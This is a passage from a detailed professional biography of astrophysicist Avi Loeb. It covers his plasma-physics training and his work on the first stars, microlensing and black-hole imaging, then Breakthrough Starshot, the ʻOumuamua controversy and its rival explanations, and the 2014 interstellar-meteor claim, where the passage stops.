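# Avi Loeb: a professional biography, from plasma physics to the Galileo Project

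## Training in plasma physics and three decades of astronomy at Harvard

Abraham "Avi" Loeb (born 26 February 1962) is an Israeli-American theoretical physicist and the Frank B. Baird Jr. Professor of Science at Harvard University. He works on astrophysics and cosmology, and earned his standing among astronomers with calculations about the first stars, black holes and the bending of light by gravity. Since 2017 he has become far better known for arguing that some objects from outside the Solar System may be alien technology, beginning with ʻOumuamua, the first such object confirmed. In June 2026 he became chair of a council of outside scientists that advises the White House on unidentified anomalous phenomena, the US government's term for UFOs. In an Associated Press report on the appointment, *Harvard professor with polarizing alien theories is picked to lead*, Collin Binkley (2026) described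 Loeb as a "polarizing" astronomer known for "splashy theories about alien visits".

Few of Loeb's critics doubt his ability, but they object to how little evidence he accepts for extraordinary claims, and to his making such claims about comets, asteroids and meteors, which he did not study for most of his career. In a 2021 Smithsonian Magazine profile by Jennie Rothenberg Gritz, Karen Meech, a University of Hawaii astronomer who helped collect the ʻOumuamua data, asked why anyone would jump to the most extreme explanation, and wished Loeb had kept closer to the scientific process. In the same profile, Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from other civilizations, said he thinks Loeb is wrong about ʻOumuamua. But he added that people would ignore the same claim from an unknown, and that a former chair of Harvard astronomy has to be taken at least somewhat seriously.

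### Talpiot, Soreq and a thesis on particle acceleration

Loeb grew up on a farm in Beit Hanan, a village near Tel Aviv, and as a teenager preferred philosophy to physics. In 1980, at 18, he entered Talpiot, a programme that the Israeli military had started a year earlier to train the country's strongest school-leavers to develop defence technology. Its recruits, about 25 a year, studied science at university and trained with different branches of the army. Loeb parachuted and drove tanks. He told Abigail Klein Leichman in *Profile of Avi Loeb* that the training was meant to show recruits what goes on in the army before they started building devices for it.

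Graduates of the programme generally went on to combat units, but the army let Loeb continue with research at the Soreq Nuclear Research Center. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a BSc in physics and mathematics (1983), an MSc in physics (1985) and a PhD in physics (1986), all from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He was 24 when he received the PhD. Both theses dealt with plasmas, gases so hot that electrons have come loose from their atoms, so the gas responds to electric and magnetic fields. The master's thesis modelled the shock waves that powerful lasers and spark discharges produce.

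The doctoral thesis, *Particle acceleration to high energies and amplification of coherent radiation* (1986), proposed a way to accelerate charged particles with a laser. An electron in a magnetic field moves in a spiral. If a laser beam shines along the field, and the beam's electric field rotates at the rate at which the electron circles, the light pushes the electron forward on every turn, much as a parent pushes a swing. The obvious difficulty is that an electron circles more slowly as it gains energy, an effect of relativity, and so ought to fall out of step with the light. But it also moves faster along the beam, so the waves overtake it less often and it meets them at a lower frequency. For a wave travelling at the speed of light the two effects cancel. The condition for staying in step is

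γ(1 − v/c) = eB/(mω),

where γ is the electron's energy in units of its rest energy, v its speed along the beam, c the speed of light, B the magnetic field, ω the frequency of the laser, and e and m the electron's charge and mass. Both sides stay constant while the electron accelerates. An electron that starts in resonance remains there, hence the name autoresonance.

Loeb calculated that a glass laser with an intensity of 10^18 watts per square centimetre could accelerate an electron beam from 0.25 to 2.5 billion electronvolts in one metre, along a magnetic field of 100 kilogauss. For a plasma of electrons and positrons, he found that the energy grows as the two-thirds power of the distance, so a machine eight times as long would deliver four times the energy. Nobody had built such a machine. Loeb and his adviser Lazar Friedland published the scheme in 1986, and interest in it continued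 after his thesis. *A cosmic Zevatron based on cyclotron auto-resonance* (2020) applies it to an open problem, the origin of cosmic rays with energies around 10^21 electronvolts. The paper was meant to show that the mechanism should work under realistic conditions, since the existing calculations had assumed idealized ones.

While working on his thesis, Loeb also worked on a weapon. A gun fires a projectile with hot gas, and the projectile's speed is limited because pressure waves travel through the gas at roughly the speed of sound. In a September 2024 essay, reproduced in part in Anomaly Archives' *Loeb, Avi*, Loeb explained that burnt propellant reaches a few thousand degrees, its sound speed is about a kilometre per second, and the projectile cannot go faster than about twice that. The speed of sound rises with temperature and falls with the weight of the gas particles, so a hotter, lighter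 gas can push a projectile faster. The group at Soreq used electric discharges to turn light materials such as polyethylene into plasma behind the projectile. The weapon was intended to chase ballistic missiles.

This brought in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983 and that the press nicknamed "Star Wars". Accounts of Loeb's part differ. According to the Harvard Department of Astronomy's *Avi Loeb* page, he led the first international project that the initiative supported, from 1983 to 1988. Gritz writes in Smithsonian Magazine that the initiative's leaders invited him to Washington to present his method, and then scaled it up themselves. Loeb's essay is the most detailed account and largely reconciles the two. He proposed the method with an experimentalist, Zvi Kaplan, and led the theoretical work from the age of 21.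 They presented it to the initiative's director, General James Abrahamson, when he visited Israel in 1984. Abrahamson chose it for funding, and the invitation to the United States followed. Loeb therefore led the theory in a project he had helped to start, which is somewhat less than leading the whole project. In his curriculum vitae, he also describes a smaller role than the biographies do. He lists himself as head of a theoretical group on electromagnetic propulsion from 1985 to 1988, and includes a 1988 patent on which Kaplan's name comes first.

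### From Princeton to a Harvard chair

The American visits ended Loeb's career in plasma physics, as Robert Irion recounted in a profile for Science (2013). Marshall Rosenbluth, the leading plasma physicist of the time, steered Loeb towards the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research centre in Princeton. At the institute, Freeman Dyson suggested that he speak to the astrophysicist John Bahcall, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Bahcall invited him for a month and then offered him five years, on the condition that he switch from plasma physics to astrophysics. Loeb, who by most accounts knew almost no astronomy, called the offer a "wild risk" on Bahcall's part and told Irion, "I owe him my career".

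The switch was smaller than it sounds. Loeb's membership began in 1988, but he, Bahcall and three other physicists had already published together in 1987 on how neutrinos cooled the supernova that appeared that year in a neighbouring galaxy. Several of his first papers at the institute dealt with how elements drift through the Sun's interior, which is a plasma.

Harvard hired Loeb as an assistant professor in 1993. Colleagues warned him that promotion was unlikely. Jonathan Grindlay, a Harvard astrophysicist, told Irion that the university then treated junior faculty almost as "a glorified postdoc". Harvard decided to keep Loeb after Cornell University and the Weizmann Institute in Israel had both offered him tenure. Leichman places that decision three years after his arrival, and Irion nearly four. Loeb became a full professor in 1997 and has held the Baird chair since 2012. The American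 Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Abraham Loeb* entry records his election to the academy in 2012 as well.

### The first stars and reionization

A few hundred thousand years after the big bang, the universe had cooled enough for electrons and protons to combine into neutral hydrogen. It then stayed dark until the first stars and galaxies formed. Starting about 100 million years after the big bang, their ultraviolet light split the hydrogen back into electrons and protons, a process called reionization. When Loeb took up the subject in the 1990s, no telescope could see that far back, and the questions were which objects had caused reionization, how it had spread and what trace it might have left.

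Loeb used relatively simple equations to follow the physics of a primordial gas cloud. A cloud must cool before it can collapse into stars, and in the early universe, without heavier elements, small clouds could cool only through molecular hydrogen. In 1997, Loeb, his student Zoltán Haiman and the Cambridge astronomer Martin Rees showed that weak ultraviolet light from the very first stars would destroy these molecules long before it could ionize the universe. The first stars therefore shut down star formation in clouds like their own, and most of the ionizing had to come from larger objects, which could cool by other means. Loeb and Rennan Barkana reviewed the field in two long papers published in 2001, *The Reionization of the Universe by the First Stars and Quasars* and *In the Beginning*. In the picture that emerged from this work, bubbles of ionized gas grow around the sources of light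 and merge, until the neutral gas is full of holes like a sponge.

Loeb also worked out how to observe neutral hydrogen in the early universe. The gas gives off radio waves 21 centimetres long, which the expansion of space stretches on their way to Earth. Waves that left when the universe was a tenth of its present size arrive 2.1 metres long, and earlier waves arrive longer still. A radio telescope tuned to one wavelength therefore shows the hydrogen as it was at one time, and observations at a series of wavelengths would give a three-dimensional map of the hydrogen as it disappeared.

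Observations have supported the general account. The spectra of distant quasars, which are galaxies lit up by a feeding black hole, show that the last neutral hydrogen vanished roughly a billion years after the big bang. The radio map has been much harder to make. In 2018 the EDGES experiment in Western Australia reported a dip in the radio background that might come from the time of the first stars, but in 2022 the SARAS 3 team in India looked for the same dip and did not find it. Irion reported that colleagues credit Loeb with the theory behind large radio telescopes in Australia, Europe and South Africa. Richard Ellis, then at the California Institute of Technology, said that Loeb had "done more than anybody" to explain why the period matters and what instruments were needed to study it, though Ellis had written a book on the subject with him.

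### Finding planets by microlensing

In 1992, three years before anyone had found a planet around another ordinary star, Loeb and Andrew Gould studied how to find one by gravitational microlensing. When one star passes almost exactly in front of another, its gravity bends the background star's light, making that star appear to brighten and fade smoothly over some weeks. Shude Mao and Bohdan Paczyński had pointed out in 1991 that a planet next to the lensing star would disturb this pattern. Gould and Loeb worked out what the disturbance would look like for systems resembling the Sun's, and how observers could detect it.

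A planet acts as a small lens alongside its star, adding a short flare to the slow one the star produces. The width of a lens grows with the square root of its mass. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its flare lasts around a thirtieth as long as the main event, or a day or so in a month. Several observatories must watch a promising star around the clock to avoid missing such a short flare. For a star like the Sun halfway to the centre of the galaxy, the most strongly magnified light passes the star at about four times the Earth-Sun distance. Jupiter happens to orbit at about five times the Earth-Sun distance, which makes the odds of detecting a planet like it better than one might expect.

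In 2004 astronomers announced the first planet found by microlensing, and they have since found more than two hundred this way. Most other methods are better at finding planets close to their star or to Earth. In 2013 Irion still described microlensing in Science as the only method that exposes planets in distant parts of the Milky Way. Loeb continued to apply microlensing to other objects, including quasars and the afterglows of gamma-ray bursts, the most powerful explosions known.

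### The silhouette of a black hole

No light escapes a black hole, but hot gas falling towards one shines brightly, so the hole should appear as a dark patch against the glow. Light that passes too close spirals in, which makes the silhouette of a non-spinning black hole about 2.6 times as wide as its event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. The best target was Sagittarius A-star, the black hole of four million solar masses at the centre of the Milky Way. Its silhouette is about 50 millionths of an arcsecond across as seen from Earth, so only an Earth-sized network of radio telescopes could make it out. In 2000, Heino Falcke, Fulvio Melia and Eric Agol had already proposed looking for it.

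Loeb and Avery Broderick, then a fellow at Loeb's institute at Harvard, asked what else such a network could reveal. The gas around Sagittarius A-star flares, sometimes with hints of a regular period, which suggested that bright clumps were orbiting the black hole. In *Imaging Bright Spots in the Accretion Flow Near the Black Hole Horizon* and *Imaging Optically-Thin Hot Spots Near the Black Hole Horizon of Sgr A*, both written in 2005, they traced rays of light through the curved space around the hole and computed the pictures that an orbiting clump would produce. *Testing General Relativity with High-Resolution Imaging of Sgr A* (2006) explains that a moving clump, unlike steady gas, lights up a new region of space at each point of its orbit, so several clumps at different distances would together map the hole's gravity. The path of the image across the sky and the changing polarization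 of its light would both depend on how fast the hole spins. Even their simplest model fitted the data of the time, and they cautioned that it "would be premature" to say that anyone had measured the spin.

In 2018 astronomers using GRAVITY, an instrument in Chile that combines four large telescopes, saw flares moving in loops close to Sagittarius A-star, as the clump model requires. The first picture of a black hole's silhouette, released in April 2019, showed a much larger black hole in the galaxy M87. A picture of Sagittarius A-star followed in 2022. Both show a dark centre surrounded by a bright ring of the size that general relativity predicts. Theorists still build on the hot-spot calculations, for example in *Forward Ray Tracing and Hot Spots in Kerr Spacetime* (2024).

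### Speculative work, preprints and peer review

In all three lines of work, observers could use a calculation to decide where to point a telescope. Loeb made this a principle. He told Irion that it is "dangerous to work on abstractions with no feedback from data", and he steered students away from what he called "theory bubbles". By the same reasoning, a strange idea is acceptable if somebody can test it, and he had published several strange ideas well before 2017. With T. J. Cox he simulated the coming collision of the Milky Way with the Andromeda galaxy, and named the result Milkomeda. With Edwin Turner of Princeton he proposed looking for the lights of alien cities, and testing the method on the outskirts of the Solar System. He urged young astrophysicists to spend a fifth of their research time on risky projects. In 2013 he said of colleagues who disapproved, "frankly, I don't care".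 The turn his work took after ʻOumuamua surprised people, but he had already been pursuing such ideas as a sideline for some years.

Loeb's way of publishing changed more. Scientific journals normally use peer review, in which experts who had no part in the work advise the editor to accept a manuscript, reject it or ask for changes. Passing peer review means that some qualified people looked for serious errors and the authors answered them, not that the result is right. A preprint is a paper made public before peer review. Astrophysicists routinely post preprints so that colleagues can read results months early, and Loeb's papers with Broderick circulated this way. The practice causes little trouble when the readers are specialists who know what they are reading, but more when the claim is about aliens and newspapers report it the same day.

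Irion counted 430 papers in 2013. By late 2025, the numbered list of papers and essays in Loeb's curriculum vitae had 1,837 entries, but 43 of the latest 50 were essays on Medium, a website where anyone can publish without an editor or reviewer. The Center for Astrophysics' *Professor Avi Loeb* page reports over a thousand papers and an h-index of 135 (135 papers with at least 135 citations each), which is very high for an astronomer.

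### Offices and the Black Hole Initiative

Loeb chaired the astronomy department for three terms, from 2011 to 2020, longer than anyone before him. Throughout that time he also directed the Institute for Theory and Computation, a group within the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics that hires young theorists on fellowships. One colleague told Irion that in recruiting them "no one can compete". Loeb no longer directs the institute; the department's page still lists him as director from 2007 to the present, but the newer page at the Center for Astrophysics gives the dates as 2005 to 2026. Besides holding the Baird chair, he now directs the Galileo Project, his search for physical traces of alien technology, and chairs the new government council, which Adam Kovac (2026), in *The White House goes all in on aliens*, described as meant to advise both the administration and the intelligence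 agencies.

Loeb joined the National Academies' Board on Physics and Astronomy in 2014, became vice chair in 2016 and was chair from 2018 to 2021. The board organizes expert advice to the government on research in both fields. He also sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology during Donald Trump's first term. His curriculum vitae gives the year as 2020, while the newer biography gives 2019 to 2020. These were mainstream appointments, and he held both after he had first suggested that ʻOumuamua might be artificial.

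The largest institution he founded at Harvard in these years was the Black Hole Initiative, a research centre that brings together astronomers, physicists, mathematicians and philosophers. It opened in 2016, a century after Karl Schwarzschild solved Einstein's equations for what later turned out to be a black hole, and describes itself as the world's first centre devoted to the subject. Stephen Hawking flew in to speak to a full hall on 19 April. In the John Templeton Foundation's *The Black Hole Initiative*, Sheperd Doeleman, who co-led the project, explained that it included philosophers because black holes are so extreme that quite different fields use them as touchstones. Loeb told Alec Grigorian, in *Black Hole Initiative Receives Funding* (2016), that he wanted to bring together people who "otherwise do not meet very often".

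The John Templeton Foundation, which supports research on large questions in science, philosophy and religion, paid for all of the Black Hole Initiative's first phase with $7.2 million over three years. In 2019 it renewed the grant for the same amount, splitting the cost equally with the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, according to the Templeton Foundation's *Beyond the First Glimpse*. The Harvard Gazette's *Black Hole Initiative funded for three more years* reports that the first three years produced a graduate programme, a weekly colloquium and more than a hundred papers.

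The Event Horizon Telescope, the worldwide network of radio dishes that took the picture of the black hole in M87, ran its operations from the offices of the Black Hole Initiative. The two are separate organizations, and the picture was the work of an international collaboration of more than two hundred people, directed by Sheperd Doeleman. Loeb contributed by helping to work out, more than a decade earlier, what such pictures could show, and by running the centre that housed the telescope's headquarters as its founding director. He stepped down in 2021, the year he started the Galileo Project, and the historian of physics Peter Galison, one of the initiative's founders, now directs the initiative.

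## Breakthrough Starshot, ʻOumuamua and the book Extraterrestrial

On 12 April 2016, a week before Stephen Hawking spoke at the opening of the Black Hole Initiative, he and Loeb appeared in New York at the launch of Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send tiny spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Yuri Milner, a wealthy technology investor, promised $100 million for the research. Breakthrough Initiatives' *Internet Investor and Science Philanthropist Yuri Milner & Physicist Stephen Hawking Announce* lists Milner, Hawking and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook as the board. It names Pete Worden, a former director of NASA's Ames Research Center, as head of the programme and Loeb as chairman of its advisory committee. The committee had 25 members, including Freeman Dyson, Martin Rees and Edwin Turner, whom Loeb knew from earlier work. According to Loeb's page at the Center for Astrophysics,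 he was chairman from 2015 to 2024.

Accounts differ on who persuaded Milner. The Forward's *This Israeli Scientist Is Searching for Aliens* credits a slide presentation that Loeb prepared on a goat farm, but it confuses the project with Breakthrough Listen, Milner's search for alien radio signals. In Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, by Sarah Scoles, the physicist Philip Lubin remembers meeting Milner in January 2016 and seeing his own plan for interstellar flight on the table, covered in yellow notes. Kevin Parkin, Starshot's systems director, writes in *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model* (2018) that Loeb's team at Harvard checked the idea with a simple spreadsheet, while Lubin's team in California built a fuller mathematical model. Robert Forward had already proposed using lasers to push sails to the stars in 1962, two years after the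 first laser.

### Pushing a sail with a laser

A rocket has to carry its fuel, and today's fastest spacecraft would need about 30,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri. Starshot would leave the engine on the ground. Light has no mass, but it carries momentum, so it pushes on whatever it hits. A beam of power P delivers momentum at the rate P/c, where c is the speed of light, and a mirror that sends the light straight back receives twice that:

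F = 2P/c.

At 100 gigawatts the force is about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. It would accelerate a two-gram craft at about 34,000 times the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface. The craft would reach a fifth of the speed of light in three minutes, when it would be more than five million kilometres away. The journey would then take about 22 years, and the first signals would take another four to reach Earth.

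Parkin's more realistic design needs nine minutes. The craft weighs 3.6 grams, including a sail that is 4.1 metres across and reflects 70% of the light. For the first three minutes the laser must run below full power so that the sail does not overheat, which limits the force to 520 newtons. After that the beam spreads wider than the sail, and by the end less than a fifth of the light hits it. The laser array would be 2.7 kilometres wide, deliver up to 200 gigawatts and cost $8 billion to build. That price assumes lasers at one cent per watt, about a ten-thousandth of what they cost when Parkin wrote. The electricity for each launch would cost $6 million.

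The laser is probably the hardest part. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, describes a system about 100,000 times beyond the current state of the art, in which the light waves from 100 million small lasers must stay in step. Researchers have done this with tens of lasers in a laboratory. The atmosphere also distorts the beam, and correcting the distortion would take millions of adjustments every second.

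The sail must keep itself in the beam because nobody on the ground could steer it in time. It can veer off course within milliseconds, while light takes up to 134 seconds to reach it and return. A cone-shaped sail tends to slide back to the centre of the beam, and James Benford, who led the sail team, reports that small carbon cones did so in microwave experiments. A flat sail can do the same if fine patterns on its surface deflect the light sideways, but engineers have assembled only millimetre-sized pieces of the leading material, silicon nitride.

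The craft then has to send data back from four light-years away with a transmitter that weighs almost nothing. Benford says the aim is to return 100 kilobytes, which might take decades to arrive. Mason Peck, a Cornell engineer on the committee, told Scientific American that Milner wanted things like video, whereas Peck thought a single yes-or-no answer would be worth having.

Milner's project spent far less than $100 million. Lubin estimates that it paid out $4.5 million on about 30 contracts, and says his own group received less than $200,000 over eight years. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026), Benford calls the $4.5 million figure absurd and puts the cost at $25 million, including meetings and the standing staff of advisers. The two estimates probably differ partly because they count different things. Both men participated in the project, which has not published its accounts.

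Worden confirmed to Scientific American by email that Starshot is on hold and said he was trying to pass parts of the work to others. Benford dates the pause to 2024, the year Loeb's chairmanship ended, and insists that nobody has cancelled the project. He considers it a success because its first phase was meant only to look for anything that made the mission impossible, and it found nothing. That is a fair reading of the first phase, but most of the solutions exist only on paper, and the final report, written in 2023, was still unpublished in March 2026. Work on sails continues elsewhere. Greenwood (2026), in *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years*, reported on a new ultrathin sail material in December 2026. The article describes Starshot as though it were still running but doesn't indicate that Milner has resumed funding.

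### An object that accelerated without a tail

Loeb had been working on light sails for about two years when the Pan-STARRS1 telescope in Hawaii discovered ʻOumuamua on 19 October 2017. It had entered the Solar System at 26 kilometres per second, too fast for the Sun to hold it. Telescopes showed only a point of light, which brightened and faded about tenfold over several hours. Astronomers inferred that it was tumbling and had an extreme shape, like either a cigar or a pancake. One widely used model estimates its dimensions as 115 by 111 by 19 metres, assuming it reflects a tenth of the light that falls on it. Nobody measured how reflective it was, so its size remains uncertain.

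ʻOumuamua had passed the Sun at a quarter of the Earth's distance, close enough to turn a comet's ice to gas, but large telescopes found no tail, dust cloud or gas. Micheli, Farnocchia and colleagues (2018) then found, in *Non-Gravitational Acceleration in the Trajectory of 1I/2017 U1 (ʻOumuamua)*, that gravity alone could not explain its path. They fitted an orbit to 209 measured positions, 30 of them from the Hubble Space Telescope. Some positions lay far from the best gravity-only orbit, one by 20 arcseconds. When they added a push away from the Sun that weakened with the square of the distance, their measure of the total mismatch fell from 1,082 to 91.

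At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the push would have been about five millionths of a metre per second squared, less than a thousandth of the Sun's gravity. But the detection was very secure. The measured push was 30 times its estimated error, and the team still found it when they used only ground-based data or mainly Hubble data.

Micheli and colleagues thought escaping gas was the most plausible cause of the push on ʻOumuamua. On a comet, sunlight turns ice into gas on the warm side, and the gas pushes the comet the other way. Their model came within a factor of two or three of the observed push, but it also predicted 0.4 kilograms of dust per second, which the images should have shown unless the grains were unusually large. They also considered the pressure of sunlight, but rejected it because ʻOumuamua would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less dense than an asteroid. ESA/Hubble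 (2018) added in a press release that the object was unlikely to be a spaceship, since thrusters do not usually push so smoothly and the object was tumbling on all three axes.

### Bialy and Loeb's calculation

Four months later, Loeb and Shmuel Bialy, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, returned to the explanation that Micheli's team had rejected. Bialy and Loeb (2018), in *Could Solar Radiation Pressure Explain 'Oumuamua's Peculiar Acceleration?*, dropped the assumption that the object was a solid lump. If sunlight pushes an object of area A and mass m, the acceleration is

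a = C × p × A/m,

where p is the pressure of sunlight on a black surface and C runs from 1 for a black surface to 2 for a perfect mirror. At the Earth's distance p is about 4.5 micronewtons per square metre. Bialy and Loeb set a equal to the published acceleration, 4.92 millionths of a metre per second squared, and solved for the mass per unit area. They got 0.93 kilograms per square metre, multiplied by C.

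With so little mass per unit area, a black sheet as dense as water would be 0.9 millimetres thick, and one as dense as rock 0.3 millimetres. If ʻOumuamua reflected a tenth of the light falling on it, its brightness would imply an area of about 8,000 square metres and a mass of seven or eight tonnes.

Bialy and Loeb then asked whether such a thin object could survive a long journey. Gas between the stars would gradually slow it down, but it could travel about 30,000 light-years before sweeping up its own mass in gas. Dust would vaporize it even more slowly, and its rotation would not tear it apart, even if it were as weak as a comet.

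None of this is very controversial, but the calculation assumes that sunlight pushed ʻOumuamua, and the thinness follows from that assumption. Nobody had weighed the object or measured its thickness.

Bialy and Loeb wrote that such an object would belong to a new class, produced either by an unknown natural process or artificially. They suggested a discarded light sail, noting that Japan had already flown one, IKAROS, and that Starshot was designing another. They also raised a "more exotic" possibility, a working probe sent to the Earth on purpose. They argued that finding ʻOumuamua so soon implied that every star ejects about 10^15 such objects, between 100 and 100 million times more than theorists had predicted, and that a probe aimed at the Earth would remove the discrepancy. But that estimate rests on a single discovery, and the predictions differ by a factor of a million. The paper passed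 peer review at the Astrophysical Journal Letters. In it, Bialy and Loeb disclosed a grant from the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, the charity associated with Starshot.

### Objections to the sail

ʻOumuamua was tumbling, so a sail would not always have faced the Sun and received the full push. A flat sheet turning at random, whether black or mirrored, gets on average half the push of a black sheet facing the Sun. The sheet would therefore need to be about twice as thin, which is awkward but not impossible. The direction of the push is harder to explain with a sail. Sunlight pushes a tilted mirror partly sideways, and if the sheet spun about a fixed axis, the sideways pushes might not cancel. Micheli and colleagues found that adding sideways forces barely improved their fit, and *Revisiting the trajectory of the interstellar object 'Oumuamua* (2023) also favours a push straight away from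 the Sun. Escaping gas can also produce such a push.

Another problem is that ʻOumuamua faded only about tenfold, while a flat sheet 100 metres wide and less than a millimetre thick should almost disappear when seen edge-on. Bialy and Loeb had allowed for a curved sheet or a hollow cone, which would always show some surface. A natural object could also be light enough for sunlight to push. *Could 1I/'Oumuamua be an icy fractal aggregate?* (2019) proposes a loose, lacy structure of ice grains. A compact body 100 metres across would need a density roughly a hundredth that of air, and nobody has seen a body of that size with such a low density.

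Radio telescopes detected no signals from ʻOumuamua, down to a fraction of the power of a mobile phone. That counts against a probe that was transmitting at the time. Loeb answers that a discarded sail would be silent and would tumble. His answer is consistent, but it means that two of the most obvious tests, for radio signals and for tumbling, could not have counted against his preferred version.

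Loeb often cites 2020 SO, an object that Pan-STARRS discovered in September 2020. It had no tail, sunlight was pushing it, and it turned out to be a rocket stage from a 1966 Moon mission. The case shows that astronomers can detect a thin-walled artificial object by the push of sunlight. But they identified this one by tracing its orbit back to Earth and matching its colours to steel, and nobody has comparable evidence for ʻOumuamua.

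### Hydrogen, nitrogen and water ice

Several astronomers looked instead for a gas that could push ʻOumuamua without being seen. Ordinary water ice takes too much energy to evaporate, so they turned to ices that need less. Seligman and Laughlin (2020), in *Evidence that 1I/2017 U1 ('Oumuamua) was composed of molecular hydrogen ice*, proposed frozen hydrogen, although nobody has ever found a body made of it. Hydrogen ice evaporates very easily, and losing layer after layer would have made the object flatter or longer. Loeb and Thiem Hoang objected that hydrogen ice would evaporate long before it reached the Solar System.

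Another proposal was that ʻOumuamua was a fragment of nitrogen ice, which is known to exist on Pluto's surface. Jackson and Desch (2021), in *1I/'Oumuamua as an N2 ice fragment of an exo-Pluto surface*, calculated that such a fragment would match the observed push if it measured 45 by 44 by 7.5 metres and reflected 64% of the light, much as Pluto's surface does. They proposed that a collision knocked it off a Pluto-like world around a young star 400 to 500 million years ago. Loeb and his student Amir Siraj replied that the Galaxy could not contain enough nitrogen ice, because making such fragments as common as ʻOumuamua's discovery implied would require planetary systems to have more heavy elements than all the stars contain. Their argument depends on estimating how common such objects are from ʻOumuamua alone. Loeb had used the same estimate to argue that it was a probe.

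In *Acceleration of 1I/'Oumuamua from radiolytically produced H2 in H2O ice*, Bergner and Seligman (2023) proposed an explanation for the object's acceleration that requires only a comet made largely of water ice. Cosmic rays break up water molecules near the comet's surface during its long journey, and some of the hydrogen stays trapped in the ice. When the Sun warms the ice, its structure shifts and the hydrogen escapes, although most of the water stays frozen. Laboratory experiments have shown each of these steps. The mechanism works best on a small body because cosmic rays affect mainly the top few metres. On a comet kilometres across, that layer would release too little hydrogen to move the whole body noticeably.

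In *Implications of evaporative cooling by H2 for 1I/ʻOumuamua* (2023), Hoang and Loeb pointed out that this model ignores a basic cooling effect: escaping hydrogen carries heat away, as sweat does from skin. The ice would therefore stay colder and release less hydrogen, and they concluded that too little would escape to explain the push. This is a serious objection to the model's numbers. Bergner and Seligman themselves called their model simple and asked for better laboratory data, and they did not fully explain the missing dust. But they made a testable prediction that small comets arriving from far away should accelerate like ʻOumuamua even when they show little or no tail.

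Some evidence supports the idea that a missing tail does not imply technology. By the end of 2024, Seligman and other astronomers had identified 14 small bodies in the Solar System, now known as dark comets, that accelerate without a visible tail. They are not exact counterparts to ʻOumuamua, because the first ones studied were not pushed directly away from the Sun. ʻOumuamua itself is too far away to observe again, but the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, should find many more small objects on which to test these ideas.

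No natural explanation has won general agreement, and Loeb is right that each requires something unusual. But a flaw in the nitrogen theory is not evidence that ʻOumuamua was a sail. The natural explanations all rely on known substances, while Loeb's requires an alien civilization for which there is no other evidence. In 2019, fourteen specialists, including Karen Meech, reviewed the data in Nature Astronomy and found no compelling reason to prefer an alien explanation.

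### *Extraterrestrial*

Loeb made his case to the public in *Extraterrestrial: The First Sign of Intelligent Life Beyond Earth*, published in January 2021. His argument combines several oddities, including ʻOumuamua's shape, its apparent brightness for its size, its extra acceleration without a visible tail, and its motion before it met the Sun. ʻOumuamua had been almost at rest relative to the average motion of nearby stars, which is true of very few stars. Loeb compares it to a buoy at sea and the Solar System to a ship that ran into it. Bergner and Seligman suggest that this motion may only mean ʻOumuamua was less than about 100 million years old, since young objects tend to move this way before passing stars and gas clouds have had time to disturb them.

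Bialy and Loeb's 2018 paper listed an artificial origin as one possibility, but in the book Loeb calls it the simplest explanation. He still describes it as a hypothesis. He does not claim to know who built the object, what it was for or whether it still worked, and he does not say that living aliens have visited the Earth. Headlines left out many of these qualifications, as did the book's subtitle.

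Much of the book is a complaint about science. Loeb writes that physicists win jobs and prizes for work on string theory and multiple universes, which no experiment has confirmed, but treat the search for alien technology as an embarrassment. Young researchers learn to avoid it because they need tenure. He compares his critics to the clerics who refused to look through Galileo's telescope, and proposes a new field, space archaeology, to search for the remains of dead civilizations. He also borrows from Pascal's wager, arguing that humanity gains a great deal by taking seriously the possibility that ʻOumuamua was artificial if it was, and loses little by searching if it was not.

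Loeb has a point about funding and careers, but his argument is less convincing as an explanation of why astronomers rejected his claim, because some of the most detailed criticism came from people who look for aliens themselves. Jason Wright, who directs a centre for that search at Penn State, later reviewed Loeb's claims about ʻOumuamua with the planetary scientists Steve Desch and Sean Raymond. Wright, unlike Desch, had no rival theory to defend. The three concluded that Loeb had overstated how strange the object was and misjudged what was already known about comets and asteroids.

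The book sold well. According to the Center for Astrophysics, it appeared in 28 editions and 25 languages, and Loeb's books have reached the bestseller lists of the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and Der Spiegel, among others. *Extraterrestrial* also made him a public figure, and some wealthy readers funded his own search, which became the Galileo Project that July.

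## The 2014 meteor, the book Interstellar and the comet 3I/ATLAS

Unlike ʻOumuamua, which left before anyone could determine what it was, a meteor can leave pieces on Earth to study. In 2019 Loeb and Amir Siraj, then a Harvard undergraduate, looked for smaller interstellar objects that had hit the Earth and concluded that a 2014 meteor was one. In 2023 Loeb dragged magnets across the Pacific floor to look for its remains. He recovered interstellar material only if the meteor came from outside the Solar System, his ship searched where it fell, and at least some of what he collected came from it.

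### A speed without an error margin

Siraj and Loeb used a public catalogue of fireballs kept by NASA's Center for Near Earth Object Studies (CNEOS). US government sensors record the flashes, and the catalogue gives a speed and direction for some of them. One entry, for 8 January 2014, describes an object moving at 44.8 kilometres per second that broke up 18.7 kilometres above the sea north of Manus Island, Papua New Guinea. Siraj and Loeb estimated that it was just under a metre wide and weighed about 460 kilograms.

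Whether a meteor is interstellar depends on its speed relative to the Sun, not the Earth, because an object orbiting the Sun can hit the Earth head-on at more than 70 kilometres per second. Siraj and Loeb (2019), in *Discovery of a Meteor of Interstellar Origin*, allowed for the Earth's motion and calculated a speed of about 60 kilometres per second relative to the Sun. At the Earth's distance, roughly 42 kilometres per second is enough to escape the Sun. For the meteor to belong to the Solar System, its recorded speed would have to be wrong by 20 kilometres per second, or 45%.

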